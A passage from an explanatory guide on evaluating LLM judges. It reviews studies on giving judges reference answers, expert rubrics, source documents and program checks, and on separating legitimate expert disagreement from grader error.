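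3. **Does it matter to the grade?** The rubric should give a reason to take points off for the fault, and correcting the fault should raise the score, as in the tests described earlier. A wrong name matters in a critique that the rubric grades for factual accuracy. It would matter less if the rubric covered only structure and style.

4. **Would an expert weigh it the same way?** Song and colleagues describe a sixth text, a short story for which the model had written only an outline. Claude and GPT both noticed this, but Claude gave it 3.0 and GPT gave it 7.1. Claude's comment was that an outline could not earn more than 5 or 6, which does not explain why it gave 3.0. It is best to ask more than one expert how many points a fault should cost. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, one examiner faulted an essay for leaving out the decisive section of the law,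 while another accepted that section as implied.

A reason that fails either of the first two questions should not count toward the score. If it fails only the last, the fault may be real and still useful to the author, but the number of points needs correcting.

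## Giving the judge reference answers, expert rubrics and outside evidence

A judge can't get facts it lacks by writing out what it knows, but someone else can supply them in the form of a correct answer, an expert's rubric, the document the work is based on, or the output of a program that checks part of the work. Each of these can make the judge agree much more closely with experts, but the wrong material can make its judgments worse than if it had none.

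### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Finance professionals wrote 160 difficult business questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from Zheng and colleagues' set and collected answers to all 200 from six models, most of them from 2024. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers as right or wrong.

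Each judge then had to pick the right answer from a pair. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| What GPT-4o saw | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| The expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The other four judges also did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, and the expert's answer helped all of them. With that answer, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without it.

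The human graders saw the same reference answers as the judge, so some of this agreement comes from that shared source. If a reference answer were wrong, the judge and the graders could agree on the wrong verdict. Krumdick and colleagues found faulty results or reasoning in 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for Zheng and colleagues' questions, and corrected them before the test.

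A company could have a model draft the reference answers and pay experts only to check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 with an expert's answer, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with a reference that someone had altered to make it wrong.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a simple explanation for why judges need this help. It assumes that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and accepts any answer that matches. Suppose there are k possible answers, the judge is right with probability c, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Then:

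chance of accepting a right answer = c

chance of accepting a wrong answer = (1 − c) ÷ (k − 1)

On questions with four options, a judge that is right 90% of the time accepts 90% of right answers and about 3% of wrong ones. A judge that is right 40% of the time accepts 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

The model fits multiple-choice questions better than written answers. A written answer can be wrong in so many ways that two independent mistakes would almost never match, so the model predicts that a weak judge should rarely accept a wrong one. But Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges tended to accept too many wrong answers in three languages. This may be because models make the same mistakes, or because judges accept plausible answers without working out their own. Giving the judge a reference answer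 reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and where people had also graded the answers, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the human grades.

### Right answers that do not match the key

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. They marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. Their average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the marks available without the official solution, and by 8.3% with it. A single human marker differed from the human majority by 5.1%, though each marker's own vote counted toward that majority.

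Giving the judges the solution mostly stopped them from accepting wrong answers. Without it, all five judges gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With it, that number fell to 2. But the number of answers that got full marks from the human markers and zero from every judge rose from 9 to 12. In one of these cases, the textbook's answer was 9.4 yards and the judges rejected 9.361.

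Other studies also found judges too strict when they had a reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge used official answers to mark GPT-4o's responses to legal questions and agreed with human raters 88.3% of the time. It accepted only about 3% of the responses that the raters had rejected, but it rejected 15% of those they had accepted, often because the responses were accurate but not specific enough. The judge marked 62% of GPT-4o's responses correct, while the raters marked 72% correct. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that relied on the reference alone wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete.

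A match with a good key is stronger evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it is wrong. The key should list acceptable ranges, units and alternative answers, and an expert should review a sample of the rejected work.

Small judges can still be too generous even with the key. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-8B had the correct answers to 755 questions about solar cells and marked 4,530 responses. Its verdicts were right 85% of the time, but it accepted 17% of wrong responses and rejected 7.3% of right ones. Only 20.4% of the responses were right, so the share it accepted was:

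0.204 × 0.927 + 0.796 × 0.170 ≈ 0.32

The judge therefore overstated the systems' accuracy by more than half, because there were so many wrong answers for it to accept by mistake.

### When the judge and the reference disagree

A reference helps only if the judge uses it, and some judges have ignored references that contradicted what they had learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by them. A correct reference can cause the same conflict when it contains something the model did not learn, such as a recent change in the law.

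The table shows how often the judges graded science questions as the key required. Always rejecting would score 50% with either key.

| Judge | Original key | Replaced key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current judges that larger models do not fix. Their results suggest that it is much less serious in some newer models, since GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points in any of eight tests. Some of the replacement answers were also absurd. The new answer to a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, could be someone who had never played football. With plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell only to 77.1%.

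Other judges have followed wrong references too readily. When Yeadon and colleagues gave their five judges false physics solutions, the error in the average mark rose from 8.3% to 31.6%. All five gave zero to some answers that deserved full marks. The prompt told them to compare each answer strictly with the solution, so they were partly doing as instructed. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), four judges checked the values that software agents entered into tools. After the researchers changed one value in the reference, the judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often on two of the three test sets.

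Judges may override a reference when it contradicts a fact they know well, and follow it when checking it would take more work, as with a physics solution or a software agent's records. In support of this, Lee and colleagues found that judges ignored the reference more often when the replacement was a famous person.

Someone setting up a judge can address both errors by having it report separately whether the work matches the reference and whether the reference itself seems wrong. An expert then needs to check only the references it flags as possibly wrong.

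### Source documents and model answers

Work such as a summary, market report or patent disclosure has no single correct version, but it must be faithful to its sources. A judge that does not see the sources may be unable to find the errors. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the cost. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

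Kumar and colleagues compared three judges on claims that people had checked against source texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge catches and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but that difference affected scores far less than access to the sources did.

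For news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary without the article worked no better than giving it neither. Adding the reference summary to the article removed 82% of the gain in precision (the share of the judge's complaints that were right) that the article had brought. The judge may have treated harmless differences between two good summaries as errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a similar problem with tasks that test whether an answer follows precise instructions. A small judge was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

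With only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text. Someone still has to find the right passages, because giving the judge a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints by about two thirds.

Missing material does more damage when an author revises in response to the judge. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a model's answers met 84% of the user's requirements, but only 70% after the model revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task. When the model was instead just told to revise, the figure was 87%, and when it was given an exact list of the failures, the figure was 90%. A company that revises its patent drafts this way should therefore make sure the judge sees the inventor's notes and the attorney's instructions.

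### Rubrics written by experts

Even when there is no single right answer, experts can list what a good answer should contain. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 realistic tasks, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion covers one point and has a weight from −10 to 10. Negative weights penalize faults, such as discussing a section of the tax code that does not apply.

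Two experts and three model judges then checked answers to 101 of the tasks against these criteria. Each judge's kappa below is its average agreement with a single expert.

| Grader | Kappa with an expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Another expert | 0.589 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |

Two judges matched the expert ceiling, even though they were inexpensive or older models. This is better than the result Song and colleagues found when each judge wrote its own rubric, though the two studies measured agreement differently. But the experts had already done much of the difficult work by deciding what to look for and how much it mattered, so the judges only had to check whether each item was there.

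Agreement on the items therefore cannot show that the rubric captures quality. Suppose the rubric for the battery draft covers only whether the claims use consistent terms, every figure has a label and the description mentions cooling. An engineer and a judge could agree on every item and give the draft full marks even if the wiring is wrong.

Akyürek and colleagues had other experts review the finished rubrics, and those experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This kind of review is good at finding bad criteria but may not reveal missing ones. To look for those, a second expert could read a few answers without seeing the rubric and list everything that should gain or lose points. If the rubric leaves out many of the items on that list, it needs more work before anyone tests a judge with it.

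The effect of a judge's mistake on the total score also depends on the item's weight. Suppose an expert gives 10 points for correct wiring, 5 for a claim to the cooling plate, 3 for matching figures and 2 for test data, and the draft fails only on wiring. It should score 10 out of 20. A judge that wrongly accepts the wiring gives it 20, while a judge that is wrong only about the test data gives it 8. Both judges agree with the expert on three of the four items, but the first is off by 10 points and the second by 2.

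Experts are less likely to leave something out of a checklist when they know exactly what there is to find. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers attacked ten computers they had set up for the purpose, then asked AI agents to investigate. Security experts turned the traces of the attacks into 280 checkpoints. For each one, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave up to 3 points for finding and explaining the problem and up to 2 for the plan to fix it. Between 60% and 70% of the attackers' actions had triggered no alert, so a judge without the checklist could easily have praised a report that missed most of them. Few kinds of professional work can be tested this way, because researchers can't stage a lawsuit or a market.

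Judges can make the same mistakes even when they have a good rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that a small, fast judge had made on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with detailed rubrics. Three larger judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. Across several datasets, the three judges' combined verdict was never more accurate than the best single judge. Adding more judges is therefore a poor substitute for expert checks on some of the verdicts.

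### Mark schemes and marked examples

Essays are harder to reduce to yes-or-no items. Yeadon and colleagues gave their judges 55 sets of short physics essays in three ways: alone, with the course's marking guidance, and with the guidance plus essays that people had already marked. Five experienced human markers gave an average of about 66 out of 100.

| What the judges saw | Average mark | Average distance from the human mark | Rank correlation |
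|---|---|---|---|
| Essays alone | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Marking guidance | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and marked examples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The average mark pools the five judges' marks, and the other columns compare the average of those marks with the average human mark.

The examples seem to have corrected the judges' harsh marking but not their inability to rank the essays. Even the small distance of 3.2 marks is unimpressive, because we estimate from the spread of the human marks that giving every set a mark of 66 without reading it would have missed by only about 2.3.

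The human markers hardly agreed with one another either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even a perfect judge's scores would have an expected correlation of only about 0.39 with the markers' average scores. The study therefore shows that examples can correct a judge's calibration, but it is a weak test of whether examples could improve its ranking.

*GPBam* (2026), a collection of German public law exams, includes a simple check that would have exposed a judge with this problem. For each case, the judges also mark the official solution, the official solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should score near the top and the other two near the bottom.

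### Evidence from a program

Software can sometimes prove that a piece of work is wrong, but giving the judge its findings may do little to improve the judge's accuracy. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Qwen3.5-122B judged whether almost 1,500 statements matched their intended meaning, which people had already labeled. A program searched each statement for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions, and the researchers added what it found to the judge's prompt.

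The judge's accuracy was 84.5% without this evidence and 84.0% with it. The program found a counterexample or a contradiction in 47 statements, and humans labeled 45 of them faulty. But the judge had already rejected 40 of the 47 without the evidence, so these findings could have corrected at most seven verdicts, about 0.5% of the total. The program missed about 95% of the faulty statements, most of which were true and consistent but about the wrong thing.

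When Che and colleagues instead let the program overrule the judge, it changed those seven verdicts. Five of the changes were improvements according to the human labels. The other two may also have been improvements, because both statements are false when n is zero and the human labelers appear to have missed this.

The same approach would suit a pitch deck. A short script could multiply users by price and fail the deck on financial consistency if the result did not match the projected revenue. The judge would not have to weigh this evidence, but it would still have to look for every other fault, because the script checks only this calculation.

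### What to supply

The table applies these findings to different kinds of work. The row on patent claims is the least certain because none of these studies tested whether such material makes a model judge agree more closely with attorneys.

| Kind of work | What to give the judge | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and questions with one right answer | A checked answer, with acceptable ranges and alternatives | Right answers that the judge rejects |
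| Summaries, reports and technical disclosures | The source, or the passages closest to each claim | Whether each complaint cites a real passage |
| Legal, financial or medical advice | An expert's weighted yes-or-no criteria | Faults that a second expert finds and the rubric leaves out |
| Investigations of a staged or fully known event | A checklist of what actually happened | Genuine findings that are not on the checklist |
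| Patent claims | The full description, the closest earlier patents and the legal tests | Whether scores fall when an attorney weakens a claim |
| Essays and criticism | A rubric and several marked examples | Ranking as well as the average mark |
| Any part that software can test | Nothing; apply the program's result as a separate rule | How many known faults the program misses |

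## Telling legitimate disagreement from error

An expert's rubric or marked examples reflect that expert's standards, which another expert may not share. When two experts score the same work differently, one of them may be wrong, or both may be applying standards a competent person could defend. Anyone testing a model judge needs to know which. Otherwise they may fault the judge for disagreeing with a mistaken expert, or excuse its mistakes because experts disagree too.

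### Experts scoring business ideas

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, released PBIG-DATA, which contains about 3,100 scores that 27 experts gave to 307 product ideas. Language models wrote each idea from a US patent. The experts had at least five years' experience in language technology, computer science or materials chemistry. They all used the same rubric, which had six criteria scored on four- or five-point scales.

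The experts rarely agreed on exact scores. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha in two of the three fields, where 0 is chance agreement.

| Criterion | Language technology | Materials chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Technical validity | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Need validity | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | 0.48 | 0.08 |

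Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts' disagreement reflects different standards and not just noise. That is plausible for some criteria. The rubric gives 3 out of 5 for innovativeness to "a use case I hadn't thought of", so two experts who know different products should sometimes give different scores. It is less plausible for technical validity, which is whether someone could build a prototype with the patented technology. That is mostly a question of fact, so some of the experts were probably wrong. Agreement may also have been lower because experts scored technical validity only for ideas they had found specific enough, which narrowed the range of quality.

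Agreement looked better when Hirota and colleagues compared only lists of the ideas each expert had scored above their own median. For each pair of experts, they divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. The results include 0.71, but also 0.43, 0.42 and 0.33.

Unlike alpha, this measure is not zero when people choose at random. If each list contains a share p of the ideas, chance alone gives about:

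p ÷ (2 − p)

With half the ideas on each list, chance would give 0.33, so 0.42 would be slightly better than chance and 0.71 much better. But many ideas must tie at the median of a four-point scale, and the lists would be longer if they included those ties. With 80% of the ideas on each list, chance would give 0.67. Hirota and colleagues do not report a chance level, so it is unclear how much of the better coarse agreement is due to chance. They could find out by shuffling each expert's scores among the ideas many times and recalculating.

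### Judges that see one expert's past scores

Hirota and colleagues then compared three kinds of judge, mostly using Qwen3 models. A rubric-only judge saw no examples. An aggregate judge also saw ideas that other experts had scored. A personalized judge saw ideas scored by the expert whose next score it had to predict.

The rubric-only judge's agreement with the experts was near zero on many criteria. The aggregate judge usually did better, and the personalized judge usually did best. If the experts differed only because of noise, an expert's own past scores would predict their later scores no better than anyone else's would. Each expert must therefore be somewhat consistent.

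The simplest way an expert can be consistent is in how strictly they score. A judge that learns that an expert rarely gives more than 2 will match more of that expert's scores, even if it learns nothing about which ideas the expert prefers. The next table removes this advantage by ignoring how high or low the scores are. For each expert, it shows the share of ideas in the expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half after nine examples. Guessing would give 0.50.

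| Criterion | Aggregate judge | Personalized judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Technical validity | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Innovativeness | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Need validity | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Market size | 0.49 | 0.67 |

On technical validity and market size, the personalized judge seems to have learned more than how strict the expert is. The expert's own scores made little difference on three other criteria and made the judge worse on innovativeness. Results for GPT-5 mini were also mixed. Its alpha with the target expert rose from 0.19 to 0.40 on need validity and from 0.05 to 0.26 on market size, but fell on competitive advantage.

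An expert can also be predictable but wrong, for example by always overestimating what a patented material can do. In one case, the idea was to use patented software for customizing screens in electronic medical records. The target expert and the personalized judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. Hirota and colleagues present this as a difference in thresholds. But the personalized judge called the idea a known use in healthcare, and the aggregate judge called it "not obvious". A search of existing products could show which was closer to the truth.

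### What experts can say about their own standards

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found that giving a model a written description of an expert's standards often made it worse at reproducing that expert's scores, though a description should help if the standards are consistent. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reproduce the scores of each of nine experts who had judged business proposals of the same kind. Their main method edits a few of the model's parameters.

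When the edit used only the expert's professional background, the model matched the expert's exact score 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, by up to 13 percentage points, and raised it for one. Most of the drops were under five points, so some may be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can use but not put into words. An investor might recognize a weak market from experience without being able to list the signs. Lin and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have rationalized their scores, because they described their criteria only after scoring the proposals. If the knowledge is tacit, the scores are a better guide than the criteria, and a model judge should learn from past scores. But if the experts rationalized, their scores may depend on something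 they would not defend, such as a proposal's polish, and a judge that learns from those scores will copy the fault.

The study can't show which explanation is right, and the model may be the problem. If the scales were the same as in PBIG-DATA, guessing would match 20% to 25% of scores. The unedited model matched 16%, worse than guessing, and 29% is only slightly better than guessing. A model this weak might not be able to use even a perfect description. Showing it a few of each expert's past scores helped with all nine experts and raised the average to 27%, but this fits either explanation.

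A better experiment would have experts write down their criteria before scoring and again afterwards, then ask a colleague to predict the scores from each version. If the colleague succeeded where the model failed, the problem would lie with the model. If the earlier version predicted the scores better, the later one would probably be a rationalization. If neither version predicted the scores but the expert's past scores did, the expert would probably be relying on tacit knowledge.

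### An exam answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* includes the answer, the marking rules and the graders' comments for the Thai bar essay mentioned earlier, so readers can follow the dispute in unusual detail. The question was about a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, which the official gazette had not yet published. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. Candidates had to decide whether the seller could make the company pay and, in a separate part, whether a purchase by the new directors bound the company.

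The candidate correctly answered yes to both parts but did not cite Section 1023/1 of Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code, which protects a seller who deals in good faith with directors who lack authority. The official model answer treats that section as decisive for the first part.

Three examiners and three models graded the answer. For a correct conclusion, the marking rules set the score by the quality of the reasoning:

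| Reasoning | Score range | Graders who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | Examiner A (1) |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | None |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | Claude 4.6 Opus (5.5), GPT-5.4 Pro (5.5), Gemini 3.1 Pro (6) |
| Good | 7–8 | Examiner B (7), examiner C (8) |
| Very good | 9–10 | None |

According to the researchers, all six graders saw the same omission and disagreed only about how much it mattered. Examiner A found it decisive, while examiner B accepted the section as implied. The marking rules don't specify how to treat an uncited section.

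A judge that gave the answer 5.5 would nearly match the examiners' average of 5.3, even though no examiner thought the answer deserved 5 or 6. The pass mark is about half, so 5.5 suggests a marginal pass, whereas examiner A would fail the answer and the other two would pass it comfortably. A score of 7 would be closer to the individual examiners, differing from them by 2.3 points on average, compared with 2.8 for 5.5.

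In the models' explanations, the missing section made the reasoning acceptable rather than good. That is a defensible third view rather than simply a compromise between the examiners, but it doesn't summarize what the examiners thought. *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, shows that an average can hide large disagreements. The model judge's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, although the highest and lowest reviewers' scores for the same solution were typically 23.9 points apart.

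The researchers treat both examiners' readings of the Thai rules as legitimate, but the published documents give some reason to doubt this. Under the rules, examiners must score each issue separately, and the model answer allots five points to each part. The missing section affects only the first part, so an examiner who gave that part zero could still give the second up to five. Examiner A's comment mentions no fault in the second part, so a total of 1 is hard to justify. Examiner B, who wrote the model answer, gave the candidate 7 despite the missing section.

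Examiner A's view also has some support. In the published translation, the candidate names only Section 66, on a company's purposes, and presents it as the seller's protection. A lawyer might reasonably call that a wrong reason, which is worse than an incomplete one. But examiner A and all three models wrote that the candidate had used Section 1023, which the translation never mentions. They may have meant that the answer relied on the idea behind that section. On another disputed answer, Claude 4.6 Opus wrote that the candidate had relied on Section 1023/1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the candidate had not named it, a disagreement that could be settled by reading the answer.

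The researchers had 23 more models score the answers. Of all 26 models, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, at 2.3, came near examiner A's average of 1.3. Someone who chooses a judge by its agreement with the examiners' average will therefore probably get the lenient reading without having decided that it is right. This evidence comes from only three answers to one question, but the pattern held for large and small models from many companies.

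### Agreeing on the qualities but not on the winner

Graders can also notice the same things but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of chat answers. For each pair, a model chose an overall winner and separately judged which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity or correctness. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two models with severe order bias.

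Nineteen judges split 11 to 8 over two answers about home workouts because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. Each judge's weights were stable, with a split-half reliability of at least 0.91, but weights differed considerably between judges. When two judges gave definite verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

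Judges who chose different winners often disagreed on the facts, so the results don't show that they differed mainly in their priorities. They agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These attributes were among those with the most influence on the overall choice. The 85.9% is an average over many attributes, some of them easy to judge. The figures also leave out attribute verdicts that changed when the two answers swapped places, which removes many of the difficult cases.

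In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals to compare and rate AI-made web pages, apps, images and videos. The professionals agreed more about whether a piece followed its instructions than about its visual appeal. One thought an advertising image was "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap.

Agreement also changed as the work progressed from first ideas to final corrections. The researchers measured it with Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone ranks the work identically. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 to 0.55 as comments turned to things people can check, such as typography. For landing pages (the pages visitors see first), it fell from 0.48 to 0.33. Hopkins and colleagues explain that all the pages worked by the final stage, so people chose by taste.

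These figures are less impressive than they look, because five people ranking at random would produce an average W of 0.2. The fall for landing pages may also have occurred because several pages were about equally good, and people with no settled preference among them ranked them inconsistently. The published results do not include repeat ratings by the same person, so they do not show whether the fall reflects differences in taste or random variation.

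### The case for calling it noise

Experts may disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with one another. Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals after about three months, and only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while the rest changed by one point. All the reported percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been very few cases, but the result is still a reason for caution. The Thai study cites a larger example of inconsistent judgment from 2014, when the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

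We can estimate how much noise contributes by comparing agreement between experts with each expert's agreement with their own earlier scores:

agreement without noise = r₁₂ ÷ √(r₁ × r₂)

The correlation between two experts' scores, corrected for noise, is r₁₂/√(r₁r₂), where r₁₂ is the correlation between their scores, and r₁ and r₂ are each expert's correlation with their own earlier scores. Suppose the experts correlate 0.50 with each other. If each correlates 0.55 with their own earlier scores, the corrected correlation is 0.91, so they rank work in nearly the same way and most of their disagreement is noise. If each instead correlates 0.90, the corrected correlation is 0.56, and they value different things. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, and it doesn't account for one expert scoring more strictly than the other.

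Sometimes an agreement statistic is low even though the annotators hardly disagree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, agreement on comprehensiveness was barely above chance, yet annotators' scores on the study's five-point criteria were within one point of each other 87% to 91% of the time. Most scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation for the statistic to measure.

Treating every difference as legitimate disagreement would also mean that no judge could be called wrong. Gemini gave full marks to the patent disclosure that seemed to misuse a cryptographic method, and that score should not count as one more perspective. A judge's disagreement needs to pass the same tests as an expert's before anyone treats it as legitimate.

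But disagreement between judges can also carry information. Gius (2025), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, studied 2,650 startups in 67 competitions. Startups whose judges disagreed more went on to raise more money, earn higher revenues and have a better chance of a successful exit, such as a sale of the company. The association was strongest for unusual businesses. Pure noise would not predict these outcomes, and a language model trained to give the judges' average score would discard this information.

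### Sorting a disagreement

The tests below apply when two graders, each a person or a model, have given the same work clearly different scores. The tests work best when both graders have scored each criterion separately and written down their reasons.

| Cause | Test | Is it legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable scoring | Each grader scores the work again without seeing the first score | No |
| Factual error | Check the disputed fact, tell both graders, and have them rescore | No |
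| Different reading of the rubric | Ask what rule each applied, settle the rule, and have them rescore | Yes, if the rubric allows both readings |
| Different strictness | Compare their scores on many works | Yes, but it needs adjusting |
| Different weighting | Compare their scores on each criterion, then their totals | Yes, unless the rubric sets the weights |

**Unstable scoring** is the first cause to check because the difference may disappear when the graders score the work again. A person should wait several weeks to forget the first score, but a model can rescore the work immediately, ideally ten times. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), at least one in five of a judge's ratings differed from that judge's most common rating. If two graders' scores are no further apart than one grader's repeated scores, the best remedy is to average several scores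 from each.

A majority vote shouldn't decide whether something is a **factual error**. Suppose two attorneys accept the battery patent draft and an engineer correctly rejects it because of the wiring. The attorneys will probably change their scores once someone explains the mistake. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), a study of how people label the logical relation between two sentences, participants explained their labels and later reviewed the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it. This method catches slips, but people can keep believing something false, so someone also has to check the facts independently.

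**Different readings** of a rubric are easiest to find by asking graders what would change their score. If examiner A would give a 7 once the candidate added the missing section number, the dispute is about whether the rubric requires that number. Whoever is responsible for the rubric should then decide and write the rule down. Until then, both readings are legitimate if the text allows both. A grader who keeps using the rejected reading after the decision is making an error.

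**Different strictness** means that one grader is more lenient in almost every disagreement. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 differed from the human verdict on 17 of 50 medical answers and was more lenient on 16 of those 17. The fact check still has to come first, because a judge that keeps missing the same danger will also look lenient. A strict standard and a generous one may both be defensible, but whether a candidate passes should not depend on who graded the work. Subtracting each grader's average bias usually fixes this, as with the lenient judge described earlier.

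**Different weighting** is likely when graders agree on the criteria but not on the total. Suppose two investors both give a pitch 8 for feasibility and 4 for market size. One gives feasibility 70% of the weight, and the other gives it 30%:

0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8

0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2

With a pass mark of 6, the graders reach opposite decisions because they weight the criteria differently, even though they agree about everything in the pitch. When graders give only overall verdicts, researchers can estimate their weights from many examples. Cao and colleagues used this approach to adjust judges to a chosen standard. Changing only the weights raised average agreement with the reference verdicts from 66.5% to 72.0%.

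Some weightings are not legitimate, however. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed Thai answers 7.5 to 8 because their conclusions were correct, even though it noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. The marking rules require examiners to grade the reasoning too, so these scores did not follow the rules.

A disagreement can have several causes, so it helps to check how much of it remains after each correction. If the graders still disagree once their scores are stable, their facts are right and the rubric permits both approaches, the remaining difference is legitimate.

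### How a judge should report a split

A judge should not reduce a legitimate disagreement to one score. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that what counts as a "novel" idea varies between legitimate viewpoints. So a single novelty score hides which meaning the judge used. A useful report states where graders agree, what exact question divides them, what score each answer leads to, and whether the choice of answer affects the decision.

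For the Thai exam answer, the report could read: "Both conclusions are correct, but the answer does not cite Section 1023/1. Two examiners treated this as a minor fault and gave passing scores of 7 and 8. One treated it as decisive and gave a failing score of 1. The marking rules do not settle which view is right, but they require a separate score for each part, so the examiner who gave 1 should confirm the score for the second part." This is far more useful to an examination board than a score of 5.5.

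A model can't reliably produce such a report by imagining what other experts might think. Almost none of the 26 models came close to the strict examiner's scores on their own. A safer method is to run a separate personalized judge for each expert, as Hirota and colleagues did, and check it against new scores from that expert. The report should also show where each view came from, because a view the model made up is not evidence that any expert holds it.

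If the same judge scores a piece of work ten times and the scores range from 5 to 7, that range shows how unstable the judge is. It doesn't show whether experts disagree, as scores of 1, 7 and 8 from three examiners would. A report that includes both kinds of variation should keep them separate. It should also give the number of experts, since a majority of two out of three examiners is not enough to show what most of the profession thinks.

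## Deciding what the judge's scores may be used for

A judge may be reliable enough to compare two drafting tools even if it isn't reliable enough to fail a particular draft. How much evidence people need before relying on a judge depends on how they will use its scores. From least to most demanding, the main uses are comparing systems on average, shortlisting, flagging work for an expert, deciding single cases, and serving as a target for revision or training. Song and colleagues recommend testing a judge at the level where people will use it, so evidence that it ranks whole systems well is not enough to justify using it to score single texts.

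### Correcting a pass rate with a small expert sample

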